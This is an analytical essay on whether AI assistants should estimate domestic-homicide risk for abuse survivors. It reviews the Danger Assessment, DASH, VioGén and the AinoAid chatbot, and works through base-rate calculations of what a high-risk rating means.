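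A developer could answer the storage objection by discarding the estimate, and most of the consent objection by telling the survivor about it and letting her decline. These steps wouldn't make the estimate accurate, nor would they satisfy NNEDV, which wants a person to make the judgement. But a person can do that only if the survivor reaches one. If she tells only the assistant, a ban on estimates protects her from a wrong rating but leaves her without anyone else's judgement of her danger.

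## The case for asking openly and leaving the judgement to the survivor

Even if AI estimates are banned, the survivor can still judge the danger herself, and supporters of a middle position want the assistant to help her do so. The assistant may name a danger sign, explain why it matters, and offer a few research-based questions that she can decline, but it may not keep a score hidden from her.

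The plainest statement of this view comes from SafeLives, a UK domestic abuse charity. In its *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), deputy chair Zoë Billingham says "the best assessment is a victim's own assessment of the danger they are in". The charity was responding to media criticism of DASH, a widely used British risk checklist that it helped to create. Researchers dispute how well DASH identifies the most dangerous cases. SafeLives wasn't writing about AI, and it also insists on trained professionals, so it doesn't want survivors to judge alone.

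### What she would read about her lease

The assistant would answer the tenancy question in full. Before suggesting a letter to the landlord, it would ask whether her partner could see the reply. Then it might add something like this:

> "You said he grabbed your throat last week. A man who has done that to his partner is more likely to kill her later, and the time around leaving can be dangerous too. I can't tell how much danger you're in. Advocates use questions to help people think about it, and I can show you a few if he won't see them. You can skip them, and I'll help with the lease either way. I can't send anyone to you, but an advocate at this number can talk with you about Friday."

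If she says yes, the assistant might ask whether he can get a gun, has threatened to kill her or has become more violent over the past year, and whether she believes he could kill her. These four questions come from the twenty-question Danger Assessment. The 2004 form, posted on the Montana Department of Justice's website, is addressed to the woman and gives its purpose as "for you to see how many of the risk factors apply". Asked on their own, the four questions are a new and untested instrument. Research supports each danger sign, but the full form's accuracy figures wouldn't apply to the shorter list.

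An assistant that offered the questions only to users it had privately rated as high risk would still be triaging them in secret, just at an earlier step. It therefore has to make the offer to everyone who discloses abuse, or base it on a fact the user can see, such as her mention of her throat. If she declines, the assistant must not go on estimating the danger without her.

### Facts that aren't in the message

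In her message about the lease, she doesn't say whether he has threatened to kill her. Perhaps he hasn't, or perhaps she didn't think a question about a tenancy was the place to mention it. A silent assessment would have to be made without knowing, and the missing fact may matter more than the one she gave. *Research Results From a National Study of Intimate Partner Homicide* (Campbell, Koziol-McLain and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 murdered women with 356 other abused women. The odds that a partner had tried to choke her were 9.9 times as high among the murdered women, and the odds that he had threatened to kill her were 14.9 times as high.

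Asking can also change what the survivor herself knows. *These Questions Have Everything That Happens to me* (Evans, Xavier Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports that when Campbell first developed the Danger Assessment, some women said at the start that the violence hadn't become worse or more frequent. After marking the past year's incidents on a calendar, 38% of them changed that answer. Software could not have found the change in their earlier words, because they would have written that there was none.

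Evans and colleagues tried a Brazilian version with 56 women at a support centre in Curitiba. About three quarters found it easy to understand, but some took the questions very literally. One woman, asked whether her partner threatened to kill her, replied that he didn't use those words, but said "he'll pass the car over me". Another thought she should answer no to a question about worsening violence because her partner had "only threatened". An assistant that asks openly can clear up such misunderstandings, which it would miss if it estimated the danger silently.

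The argument from autonomy rests partly on consent, which a silent assessment lacks, and partly on the fact that the survivor is the one who has to act. A woman who goes into a shelter may have to leave her home and friends and take her children out of school. Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study, Final Report* (2005) that she will do this only if she believes that staying isn't safe. An assistant can't arrest anyone or change the locks, so nearly all the protection it can offer depends on what she decides. She can decide better if it explains why she may be in danger.

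### How well survivors predict further violence

Leaving the judgement to the survivor makes sense only if her judgement is reasonably good. Arlene Weisz, Richard Tolman and Daniel Saunders asked 177 women who had suffered severe abuse whether they expected more, and interviewed them again four months later. Nearly all the women who had predicted no further violence were right, as were most who had strongly predicted it, according to the University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse*. Their predictions also improved on established risk factors alone. Tolman concluded that professionals must take a survivor's prediction of danger seriously even when other markers show no risk.

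*Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (Roehl, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2005), a larger study, compared women's judgement with four risk assessment methods. The researchers interviewed 1,307 abused women in New York and Los Angeles and reached 782 of them again six to twelve months later. Each woman had rated from 1 to 10 how likely her partner was to hurt her seriously in the next year. For severe reassault, these ratings had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the Danger Assessment and 0.51 to 0.60 for the other three methods. After the researchers adjusted for steps that had kept the man away, such as jail or a move to a shelter, the women's ratings were about level with two of those three.

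So a single question to the survivor did as well as some instruments with ten or more items. But 0.61 is modest, and of the 138 women whose partners severely assaulted them during the follow-up, 45 had rated the risk of serious harm at 4 or lower.

In *Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides* (2024), Sabri, Campbell and colleagues followed 150 women in rural north India for three months and found that the women's own ratings were almost as accurate as formal assessments. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.74, the same as the original Danger Assessment. A version adapted for India reached 0.80, but the researchers had chosen and weighted its questions using the same 150 women, which tends to make an instrument look more accurate than it is.

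Women may judge their own danger well because they notice things that no form covers. Gondolf and Heckert (2003), in *Determinants of Women's Perceptions of Risk in Battering Relationships*, suggest that women draw on subtler and more varied cues and keep revising their judgement as things change. Another report on men in programmes for abusers, *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, recommends that professionals ask women for their own appraisals and heed them.

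### Half of the murdered women did not expect it

The homicide evidence looks very different, since 49% of the murdered women in Campbell and colleagues' study had not thought the man would kill them. The researchers had to ask people who had known the women, and some of the women may have hidden their fear from those people. But Campbell (2004), in *Helping Women Understand Their Risk in Situations of Intimate Partner Violence*, gives about the same proportion for a group of 456 that included women who had survived.

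Two deaths in Roehl and colleagues' final report show that a survivor can recognise danger that a judge misses, and that a survivor may also turn down help when the danger is real. Galina Komar told a judge that her ex-boyfriend would kill her. The judge released him, and he tracked her down at work and shot her. After another woman's case was marked as high risk because of repeated emergency calls, a police programme offered her counselling and safety planning. She declined, and her husband shot her shortly after Christmas.

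Women can be good at predicting violence and still fail to foresee half of the murders, partly because the studies measured different things. Weisz and colleagues counted punches, kicks and death threats as severe violence, and a woman may know that her partner will hit her again without imagining that he will kill her. Most women in the prediction studies had also already gone to a court, a shelter or the police, whereas the homicide study included women who may never have told anyone.

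The rarity of near-lethal attacks explains much of the rest. In the homicide study, about half of the murdered women had believed their partner was capable of killing them, compared with about a quarter of the other abused women. Suppose those proportions hold for 1,000 abused women, 8 of whom will suffer a near-lethal attack in the next year (the 8 is an invented figure). Then 4 of the 8 believe their partner could kill them, and so do 248 of the other 992.

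That leaves 748 women who don't believe it. Of these, 744 get through the year without such an attack, so more than 99% of them seem to have judged correctly. The other 4 are half of all the women who are attacked in this way. The risk is about 1.6% among the 252 who do believe it, three times the 0.5% among those who don't. A woman's fear is therefore a real warning, but her lack of fear only lowers the estimated risk from 0.8% to 0.5%.

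Some women also have reasons to play down the danger. Roehl and colleagues describe this as a way of coping that eases the distress of trauma and lets a woman keep investing in the relationship. Weisz sees it as a survival strategy for women whose partners might kill them if they left. A woman may also sensibly rate her danger as low if she has already planned her escape and is counting on it to work.

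### Why her tone is a poor guide

The woman with the lease writes about her throat as flatly as she writes about her notice period. Assistants generally try to match a user's tone, and one that did so here would reply calmly about tenancy law. In effect, it would be judging her risk by her own sense of danger without asking her what that sense was. Her tone isn't good evidence of it, because she might be terrified and typing quickly before he gets home.

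It would be better to ask the survivor. *Do You Believe Your Partner is Capable of Killing You* (Johnson, Cusano and colleagues, 2022) reports that advocates have started to discuss survivors' own sense of lethal danger with them more actively. If a survivor says she thinks her partner could kill her, the assistant should take that seriously even if she mentions no other danger sign. If she says he never would, the assistant shouldn't rule out the possibility.

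This limits how far the assistant can defer to her. If it explained the danger of strangulation only to users who were already worried, it would miss many of the women who most needed to know. The middle position works better if the assistant makes its questions optional but always includes the sentence about her throat. Some people will find even that sentence intrusive in an answer about a lease, but it takes a few seconds to read and she can still disagree with it.

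### AinoAid, a chatbot with an open risk questionnaire

The closest working example is AinoAid, a chatbot that an EU project called IMPROVE built for survivors, their friends and professionals. *From needs assessment to usability testing* (Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues, 2025) describes its launch in Austria, Finland, Germany, Spain and the French island of La Réunion. When someone writes to it, the software finds relevant passages in a library written by domestic violence experts, and a language model turns them into a reply. The library also includes a safety plan template and a questionnaire for assessing one's own risk. Users can open the library without chatting, so a woman can think about her danger without telling the chatbot anything.

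AinoAid isn't entirely open, though, because other models check messages in the background for signs of risk. If they flag one, the system adds a card with helplines and local services. The user sees the card but not the judgement behind it, so this is a mild form of implicit danger triage. AinoAid could avoid this by showing the card to everyone who mentions abuse.

While the team was developing the chatbot, researchers interviewed 80 women in the five places about what they would want from one. Most still preferred talking to a person but liked the idea. They wanted tools for assessing their own situation and expected the chatbot to spot signs of danger and adapt its guidance, though some worried that it would miss an acute emergency. One woman described the manner she wanted as "Point out, but don't push!" The women thought the chatbot should start with open questions and avoid the word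 "violence" at first.

These interviews support open questioning more than a silent rating, but the women were mostly describing a product they hadn't used. Victim support associations recruited most of them, so those women had already found help. Women who have never approached a service might react differently.

The second study asked 669 members of a German online panel to try AinoAid. About 93% said they felt safe using it. On five-point scales where 1 was best, they gave it 2.17 for helpfulness and 2.19 for empathy. Many wanted it to remember what they had said and to ask more follow-up questions. The request for more questions is some evidence against the fear that questions drive people away. But only 115 of the 669 had experienced domestic violence themselves, and people who aren't in danger can welcome questions about it much more easily.

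Vogt and colleagues chose not to aim this stage at survivors because they didn't want to burden them with an unfinished service. They still conclude that AinoAid is a safe and effective gateway to support. People liked it and felt safe, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone contacted a service or was harmed less. Trials of online safety decision aids, in which women answer questions about danger on a screen, come closer to measuring those outcomes.

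### Alarm, the shared phone and the limits of help

Questions about being killed can frighten people. In Curitiba, five of the 56 women were too nervous to read the form and asked the researcher to read it to them. Staff there thought a woman should receive support before anyone gave her the questions, and they had already kept 21 women in crisis out of the study. An assistant can't see whether a user is shaking. It can answer her question about the lease first, ask one thing at a time and let her stop, but nobody has shown that this is enough for the most distressed users.

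Open questioning is meant to cause some alarm, since a woman who learns what strangulation can lead to has good reason to worry more. The harder problem is that it can also frighten a woman who is in little danger, although she can at least weigh the warning against what she knows about her abuser.

Her partner might also read the conversation. AinoAid has a button that switches the screen to Google, and it advises users to browse privately and clear their history. Such a button is less useful in a general assistant that saves chats to an account. A safer design would show her the questions and invite her to count her answers in her head or go through them with an advocate, so that her answers never enter the log. The assistant would not learn her answers, but on this view the questions are there to inform her.

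The remaining objection is that a woman may take the questions as a promise of help. The older Danger Assessment form, which Campbell and colleagues reproduce, ends with a request that the woman talk to her nurse, advocate or counsellor about what her answers mean. An assistant has no such person working with it. Women in the AinoAid interviews wanted an emergency button and a way to pass the conversation to a professional with their consent. Vogt and colleagues warn that direct contact with the authorities would undermine users' anonymity, and that the chatbot will disappoint people if local services can't meet the demand it creates. Before the first question, the assistant should therefore tell the woman that it can't send anyone and give her the hotline number, so that she has it even if she doesn't answer.

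## How accurately risk instruments pick out lethal cases

All three positions rely on research into danger signs. An assistant that tells the woman with the lease why strangulation is dangerous needs only one finding from it, that men who choke their partners are more likely to kill them. An assistant that silently rates her danger has to combine several signs into a judgement that separates women whose partners will try to kill them from the far larger number of abused women whose partners won't.

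Risk instruments are the best-tested way to identify lethal cases. They are also used under better conditions than an assistant has when reading a message about a tenancy, because someone asks the woman every question or looks up the answers in a file. Their accuracy is therefore a generous estimate of how accurate silent assessment would be.

### The study behind the Danger Assessment

Homicide is so rare that researchers would have to follow many thousands of abused women to see even a few killings. Campbell instead used a case-control study, which starts from the killings and looks back at what preceded them. It compared murdered women with other abused women in 11 US cities (an early report counts 12).

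In the first analysis, Campbell and colleagues started with 545 killings. They found a proxy, someone who had known the relationship well, for 373 of them, and 307 proxies agreed to a 60- to 90-minute interview. The team then dropped 87 cases because the woman was not between 18 and 50 or because the proxy knew of no earlier abuse by the man who killed her, which left 220 murdered women.

Interviewers found the comparison group by calling random phone numbers. Of 1,954 eligible women, 845 agreed to take part. A current or recent partner had physically assaulted, seriously threatened or stalked 356 of them in the past two years.

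At that stage, each "yes" on the form counted for one point. The murdered women averaged 7.4 points and the other abused women 3.2. Fifteen of the 17 danger signs tested were more common among the murdered women. The two exceptions were suicide threats or attempts by the man and by the woman, although about a third of the killers later killed themselves. The strongest sign was that the partner had used a weapon on the woman or threatened her with one, which raised the odds of murder about twentyfold.

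No cut-off worked well. A cut-off of 4 points flagged 83% of the murdered women but also 39% of the others. At 7 points, the form flagged 58% of the murdered women and 13% of the others, and at 9 points, 40% and 6%. The researchers were worried about the 42% of murdered women missed at 7 points. They called any cut-off "suggestive, not definitive" and said they would try giving the stronger danger signs more points.

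The team worked out the weights for the resulting 20-question form by comparing 310 killings with the cases of 324 abused women, then tested the form on 194 women who had survived an attempt on their lives. Between the "variable" and "extreme" bands are "increased danger", from 8 to 13 points, and "severe danger", from 14 to 17. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues give the form's AUC as 0.92. With the cut-off at "severe", its sensitivity was 0.79 and its specificity 0.86, so it missed about one in five of the women it was meant to identify and wrongly flagged about one in seven of the others.

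That is impressive for a prediction about human behaviour. If it held for living women who don't know what their partners will do, the case for estimating danger would be strong.

### Why later tests came out lower

It hasn't held up so well. When researchers tested a slightly updated version of the form against near-lethal violence, they got AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71. Its sensitivity was 0.69 in one result and 0.75 in the other, with specificities of 0.56 and 0.62. At an AUC of 0.92, the form puts about 8 pairs of women in every 100 in the wrong order. At 0.70, it gets 30 wrong. (The review also lists a positive predictive value of 0.60 for the second result. Its other figures for that result imply about 0.27, so the 0.60 is probably a mistake.)

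Garcia-Vergara and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the studies differed in several ways that could account for it.

The comparison group probably matters most. Campbell's team recruited its comparison group of abused women by calling random phone numbers, and a single assault or serious threat in two years was enough to include someone. It is much easier to distinguish a murdered woman from one who was shoved once than from one who is beaten every week. The study's data support this explanation. For a subset of women who had already been in contact with the courts, health care or a victims' service, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 and the specificity from 0.86 to 0.76.

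A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the early averages of 7.4 and 3.2 points give an AUC of about 0.84. If the comparison women had suffered worse abuse and averaged 5.2 points, the AUC would be 0.70, with the same form and the same scores for the murdered women.

Hindsight may also have made the form look more accurate than it is. A sister answering for the victim knows how the relationship ended, so she will search her memory for threats and may remember an old quarrel as one. But a proxy may also never have heard about the threats, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error was larger.

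The later tests also measured a different outcome, because they counted attacks that women survived. Some danger signs may have more to do with whether an attack kills than with whether it happens. A gun is the obvious example, because people survive strangulation more often than a shot to the head.

The last difference comes from a problem Campbell foresaw in 1986, that a warning may prevent the attack it predicts. This matters less in a case-control study, which describes the relationship as it was before the attack. In a follow-up study, the woman may move to a shelter or the man may go to jail after researchers assess her risk. If that prevents an attack, the correct warning counts as a false positive.

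An assistant would face conditions like those in the later studies. The woman with the lease is alive, her partner's next move is unknown, and many other users who disclose abuse are in serious trouble. For her, 0.70 is a better guide than 0.92, and even the 0.70 comes from women who answered the full set of questions.

### Short forms and police versions

Researchers have also built shorter instruments for hospitals and the police, and two separate instruments in Spain. The figures below come from the review by Garcia-Vergara and colleagues. Cells with two figures show two results reported in the review.

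| Instrument | Questions | Outcome | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Assessment, weighted | 20 | Killings and near-lethal violence | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Danger Assessment, later update | 20 | Near-lethal violence | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.62 |
| DA-5 (health care) | 5 | Near-lethal violence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| DA-5, later update | 5 | Near-lethal violence | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
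| Danger Assessment for Law Enforcement | 11 | Near-lethal violence | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.77 |
| Lethality Screen (first responders) | 11 | Near-lethal violence | Not given | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| SIVIPAS (Spain) | 20 | Killings and attempted killings | Not given | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| H-Scale (Spain) | 13 | Killings | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.61, 0.60 |

Sensitivity has to be read together with specificity. An instrument that flagged 80% of women at random would catch 80% of those in danger, a sensitivity of 0.80, but it would also flag 80% of those not in danger, a specificity of 0.20. The two figures add up to 1 for any random rule, so an instrument is better than chance only to the extent that their sum exceeds 1.

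The Lethality Screen flags 93% of the women who go on to suffer near-lethal violence, but also 79% of those who don't, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.14. That may be acceptable when a police officer uses the screen to decide whether to put a woman in touch with an advocate, because the call is only a small burden. But an assistant that worked this way would give almost everyone the urgent answer, so giving everyone the same message would make little difference.

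SIVIPAS has the opposite problem. It wrongly flags few women, but it misses more than half of those whose partners kill or try to kill them.

The DA-5's five questions do nearly as well as the updated 20-question form, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants an assistant to work with little information. But researchers picked those five for their value, and a woman answers all of them, whereas the message about the lease contains only the two danger signs its writer happened to mention.

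The H-Scale is the only instrument in the table tested on killings alone. Researchers used police records of 159 killings and 2,000 other cases of partner violence. Its two AUCs of about 0.8 held up better than those of the Danger Assessment's later versions, but it still flags about 4 in 10 of the women whose partners don't kill them. The rarer killings are among the women it rates, the smaller the share of its flags that would be right (calculated in the next section).

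A version of the Danger Assessment for Taiwan had an AUC of 0.86 for women who had suffered a lethal assault both recently and in the past, but 0.72 for women with a recent lethal assault and no earlier one. These instruments rely partly on the fact that a man who has nearly killed his partner before may do it again, and they are less accurate at identifying a first attempt.

### British police and the DASH checklist

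The table shows how instruments perform when researchers administer them or work from careful records. British police forces have used DASH since 2009, often in someone's home after an emergency call. An officer asks the victim 27 questions and grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. Police guidance suggests "high" when the victim answers yes to 14 or more questions, but the officer can choose a different grade.

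Police forces grade risk very differently. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an inspection in which 10 of 28 forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high risk, a gap too large to reflect real differences in danger between police areas.

Grogger and colleagues then compared the grades with what happened after about 165,000 calls to Greater Manchester Police about partner abuse. They counted any new report within a year of violence with injury, or of a sex offence, involving the same couple. This outcome is far broader than near-lethal violence, because it includes black eyes as well as permanent disability. They had considered counting only the most serious assaults, but these made up about 1% of cases, which they thought was too few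 to predict.

Officers graded the risk in 16,203 calls, of which 1,917 led to an attack. They graded 1,702 of those 1,917 as standard or medium risk, so they missed 89%. They graded 11% of the calls that led to an attack as high risk, compared with 8% of the calls that didn't. The AUC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

The researchers also compared the officers with a rule that uses only the base rate and so predicts that no call will lead to a new attack. The rule was right for 88.2% of calls, and the officers were right for 82.3%. This well-known comparison is a little unfair to the police, because the rule gets its score by missing every victim who was attacked again, and no force could use it. The comparison is better evidence that overall accuracy is a bad measure for rare events than that officers should stop asking questions.

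The team next trained statistical models on the DASH answers, weighting a missed attack about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. One model cut missed attacks from 1,702 to 634, but the published error rates imply that it flagged about half of all calls to do so. When the researchers made the models flag as few cases as the officers had, the models did only slightly better than the officers.

Models that used two years of police records on the couple did better than models that used the DASH answers, and adding the answers to the records helped very little. A policy brief from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports that models using criminal histories could find up to 1,234 of the attacks that officers missed. It recommends screening calls with those records first, then using a more sensitive questionnaire to sort real danger from false alarms.

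### A second force, with graver violence

Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, reached similar results with records from an unnamed large city police force. They used a more serious outcome, a violent or sexual crime at least as grave as assault with injury. About 3.6% of roughly 60,000 partner violence victims suffered one within a year.

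Officers had graded 96.3% of those victims as standard or medium risk. They had graded about 4.2% of all partner violence cases as high risk, so picking the same number of cases at random would have found slightly more of the victims.

A model that used criminal records, past incidents and some neighbourhood data had an AUC of 0.748, against 0.567 for the officers' grades. When it flagged the same number of cases as the officers, it found about five times as many of the victims who were later seriously harmed. Its most useful predictor was how recently the abuser had last been involved in an abuse incident. Removing every DASH answer lowered its AUC by 0.0001.

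The fivefold increase was from 4% to 19% of victims identified, so the better model still missed about four out of five at that cut-off. Turner and colleagues accept that many cases will be misclassified however the police assess them.

In both studies, as in the follow-up studies of the Danger Assessment, a high grade brings help that may prevent the attack, making the grade look wrong. Turner and colleagues tested for this as far as their data allowed and think the effect was small. Information about charges and other police outcomes didn't improve the predictions, and they cite earlier work at another force that found the same for referrals to protection panels. But they had no record of what was done for each victim, so the grades may be somewhat more accurate than they look.

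### Why the questions added so little

The Manchester data suggest that danger signs predicted poorly there partly because of how officers collected the answers. About 10% of the forms were entirely blank, and the average form had about five unanswered questions. Turner and colleagues also found that victims' accounts of an abuser's criminal history often differed from police records. They suspect that rushed interviews and little trust between officer and victim led to unreliable answers to questions that could otherwise have been useful. In their work with Spanish police data, the questionnaire performed much better, and the victim's pregnancy was the most useful item.

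In one of the Manchester models, a blank answer to the question about choking predicted further violence more strongly than either a yes or a no. Nobody knows why, but perhaps some victims were too frightened to answer, or the officer stopped asking because the situation was bad. A missing answer was clearly different from a "no", which bears directly on the lease example.

The message about the lease leaves out most of the answers too, and a system that treats the writer's silence about guns as evidence that there are none could underestimate her danger. An assistant also lacks the information that worked best in both British studies, because it can't look up how often the police have been called to her address. She may know that he was arrested in March, but the assistant would have to ask her.

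### The argument over scrapping DASH

In August 2025, the UK's safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work". The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reports that she still wanted services to use it until something better existed. She also disliked the idea of a perfect form, because a victim's danger could change within 20 minutes. Of 39 police forces that answered the BBC's questions, 20 still used DASH.

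Nour Norris, whose sister Khaola and niece Raneem were killed by Raneem's former partner in 2018, said the police had treated assessing Raneem's danger as a tick-box exercise. The Week's *Dash* reports that Bethany Fields's partner killed her in 2019, a month after the police had graded her case as medium risk.

Nobody in the dispute defended the officers' gradings as accurate. SafeLives wants the government to update DASH and asks ministers not to scrap it "without a safe, tested alternative". Its chief executive, Ellen Miller, blamed both an outdated form and the way people use it. The criminologist Heather Strang told the BBC that DASH was never designed to predict future behaviour but had gradually come to be used for that. Refuge (2025), a charity that runs services for survivors, uses DASH routinely and considers risk assessment tools essential, but supports a government-led review.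 It also says that no domestic abuse case is "low-risk" and that every survivor should be able to get support, whatever her assessed risk.

The evidence partly supports SafeLives' defence of DASH. Forms with five questions left blank are a poor test of a questionnaire, and the Spanish results suggest that better interviews would help. But defending DASH as a predictor also requires a study showing that, when trained people use it properly, it identifies the victims who later come to serious harm, and neither of the two British studies shows this.

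The police had already been moving to another form. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025) accepts that DASH has limitations when frontline officers use it. It recommends the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which the College of Policing developed with more open questions and a greater focus on controlling behaviour. According to the College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, the proportion of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38% in a pilot. This result shows greater consistency, but it doesn't show whether the expert was right about who would be attacked.

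In the chiefs' statement, the College also says it thinks predictive AI models could inform decisions about risk, but doesn't believe existing ones can replace the first interview with the victim. Those models have access to police records, which is far more information than an assistant has.

The government's response has been slower than the minister's remark might suggest. It commissioned SafeLives to gather views on how agencies handle risk, which the New Statesman (2025) criticised because the charity had built DASH, the tool in dispute. Both the Home Office and SafeLives say this work is not a formal review of DASH. In December 2025, the action plan in the Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025) promised to review and improve police risk assessments, with better training for frontline officers by 2029. By April 2026, the Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny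 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021* (2026) was describing DARA as the main tool for first-response officers.

Ministers have put more visible effort into the staff who work with the form than into the form itself. Under "Raneem's law", named after Norris's niece, domestic abuse specialists in police control rooms check risk assessments and advise officers on their way to a call. In July 2026, after Phillips had left the government, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that three times as many forces now had these specialists, according to Westminster Brief.

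### Spain's VioGén

Spain has gone further than Britain in using software to rate victims' risk. Its police have used a national system called VioGén since 2007. Officers enter information about each case, and the resulting rating determines how soon they must contact the victim again and reassess her. Turner and colleagues think other countries should copy this follow-up, since a first rating will often be wrong and danger changes. The H-Scale is based on VioGén records.

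VioGén has also assigned ratings below its top risk levels to women who were later killed. The BBC reported that the police algorithm had rated a woman named Lina at "medium" risk before her death.

Such a death is a terrible failure, but it can't show by itself how accurate the system is, because even a good instrument will miss some women who are later killed. With a sensitivity of 0.81, the H-Scale would leave about 30 of every 159 murdered women unflagged. If a reassuring rating leads officers or the woman herself to relax, she is worse off than with no rating. VioGén at least requires someone to contact her again, but an assistant that silently rated the woman with the lease as low risk would have no follow-up scheduled.

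### People the instruments weren't tested on

Almost everything above concerns women abused by men. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues note that professionals use most partner homicide instruments regardless of the sex of the people involved, but their review covers only tests on women with male partners. The sensitivities and specificities in the table therefore can't be applied to a man whose wife has stabbed him, or to a woman afraid of her girlfriend.

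Campbell and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They originally meant the Danger Assessment to cover killings of either partner by the other, and they included the question about the woman's own suicide attempts because of research on abused women who killed their partners. The study didn't look at men who were killed, so it didn't properly test that question. The first analysis also excluded women over 50.

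The Danger Assessment for Immigrants is a 26-question version for immigrant women, which researchers developed with 148 women. New questions cover the woman's preferred language, her education and whether she is married to the abuser, among other things. The version drops some familiar danger signs, including his owning a gun and her having left him after living together. Its AUC was 0.85 for severe violence, and an updated version reached 0.84 for near-lethal violence, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.63.

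Those figures are better than the general form's results in its later tests, but they come from small numbers. They suggest that the same fact can predict danger better for some women than for others. If the woman with the lease is a recent immigrant, her plan to leave on Friday may add less to her score than it would to someone else's. That wouldn't make leaving safe, so warning her about it would still be sensible.

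Djanomi Robinson of Sistah Space, a charity for women of African and Caribbean heritage, told the BBC that some of its clients score low on DASH even when its staff can tell that the situation is serious. In Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks* (2025), the criminologist Sarah Pemberton argues that the form doesn't reflect the lives of survivors from the global majority.

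When Turner and colleagues checked their model for this kind of problem, they found that its accuracy varied between ethnic groups and between richer and poorer areas, but that it predicted better than the officers did for every group. These findings are preliminary because the police had recorded the victim's ethnicity in only two thirds of cases.

The instruments are least suited to abuse by in-laws and other relatives. The Danger Assessment covers abuse by a partner. DASH is also meant to cover family and "honour"-based abuse, but the officers' grades had an AUC of only 0.551 for abuse outside couples, and most of those cases involved teenagers who were violent to their parents. SafeLives points out that DARA doesn't cover "honour"-based abuse. The Home Office has promised the police better tools for it. For now, a woman whose husband has never hit her but whose brothers-in-law have threatened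 to kill her could score close to zero on a form that covers only his behaviour.

An advocate can see when a form doesn't suit the person in front of her and can put it aside. The message about the lease shows that the partner is a man, but it includes nothing about the writer's age, her immigration status or his family. An assistant that talks openly with her about danger can ask about these, but one that rates her silently has to assume that she resembles the women in the studies.

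## What a high-risk rating means when homicide is rare

If an assistant were as accurate as the Danger Assessment in its best published test, and it silently rated the woman with the lease as high risk, the figure that would matter to her is the positive predictive value, here the share of flagged women whose partners go on to kill them. The rating and the assistant's accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to determine that figure.

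Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives that share:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all women whom the instrument flags correctly. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. When the outcome is rare, almost all women will not experience it, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

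### How often partners kill the women they abuse

Nobody directly measures the share of abused women who are killed. The usual estimate divides the number of killings, from official records, by the number of abused women, from a survey.

*Notes from the Field* (Rowh and Jack, 2024) reports that partners killed 3,991 women in the United States between 2018 and 2021, or 0.96 a year for every 100,000 women. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 5.2% of women said a partner had stalked them or been physically or sexually violent in the past 12 months. If all the women killed came from that group, its base rate of partner homicide is about 1 in 5,400 a year. Only 1.4% of women reported physical violence, and dividing by that smaller group gives about 1 in 1,500.

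In England and Wales, partners or former partners killed 176 women in the three years to March 2025, according to ONS, the UK's statistics office. ONS cautions that homicide numbers fluctuate, so three years are a safer guide than one. Its latest survey found that 9.5% of women, or roughly 2.3 million, had experienced partner abuse in the past year, which implies that about 1 in 40,000 abused women is killed each year. With the previous year's survey figure of 7.3%, the same killings give about 1 in 30,000. The apparent danger to each abused woman fell by a quarter because more women reported abuse, and ONS thinks changes to the questionnaire may have affected the size of that increase.

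Part of the gap between the countries is real. Partners kill American women about four times as often, and two thirds of the US killings involved a gun. Much of the rest comes from different definitions of abuse, since the British survey includes emotional abuse and the US figures above don't. The US survey also had a response rate of only 16.5%. A plausible base rate therefore lies anywhere between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 40,000, depending on the country and what counts as abuse.

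### A million abused women

Suppose partners will kill 1 in 10,000 abused women in the next year, or 100 in a million. At its best sensitivity, 0.79, the Danger Assessment flags 79 of those 100 women and misses 21. At a specificity of 0.86, it also flags 14% of the other 999,900 women, or about 140,000.

So roughly 1 in 1,800 flagged women dies, compared with 1 in 41,000 unflagged women. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

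| Yearly base rate | Risk for a flagged woman | Risk for an unflagged woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,500 (US, physical violence) | 1 in 270 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 1 in 5,400 (US, including stalking and sexual violence) | 1 in 960 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (illustration) | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 (England and Wales, any partner abuse) | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 164,000 |

Even in the top row, more than 99% of the women rated high risk survive the year. A woman told she is at "high risk of being killed" would probably imagine a much higher chance than 1 in 270.

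These figures are optimistic because they apply the accuracy measured in a case-control study to a million women who were not studied. Later tests of the form found lower accuracy, which puts a flagged woman's risk between 1 in 5,100 and 1 in 6,400 at the illustrative base rate.

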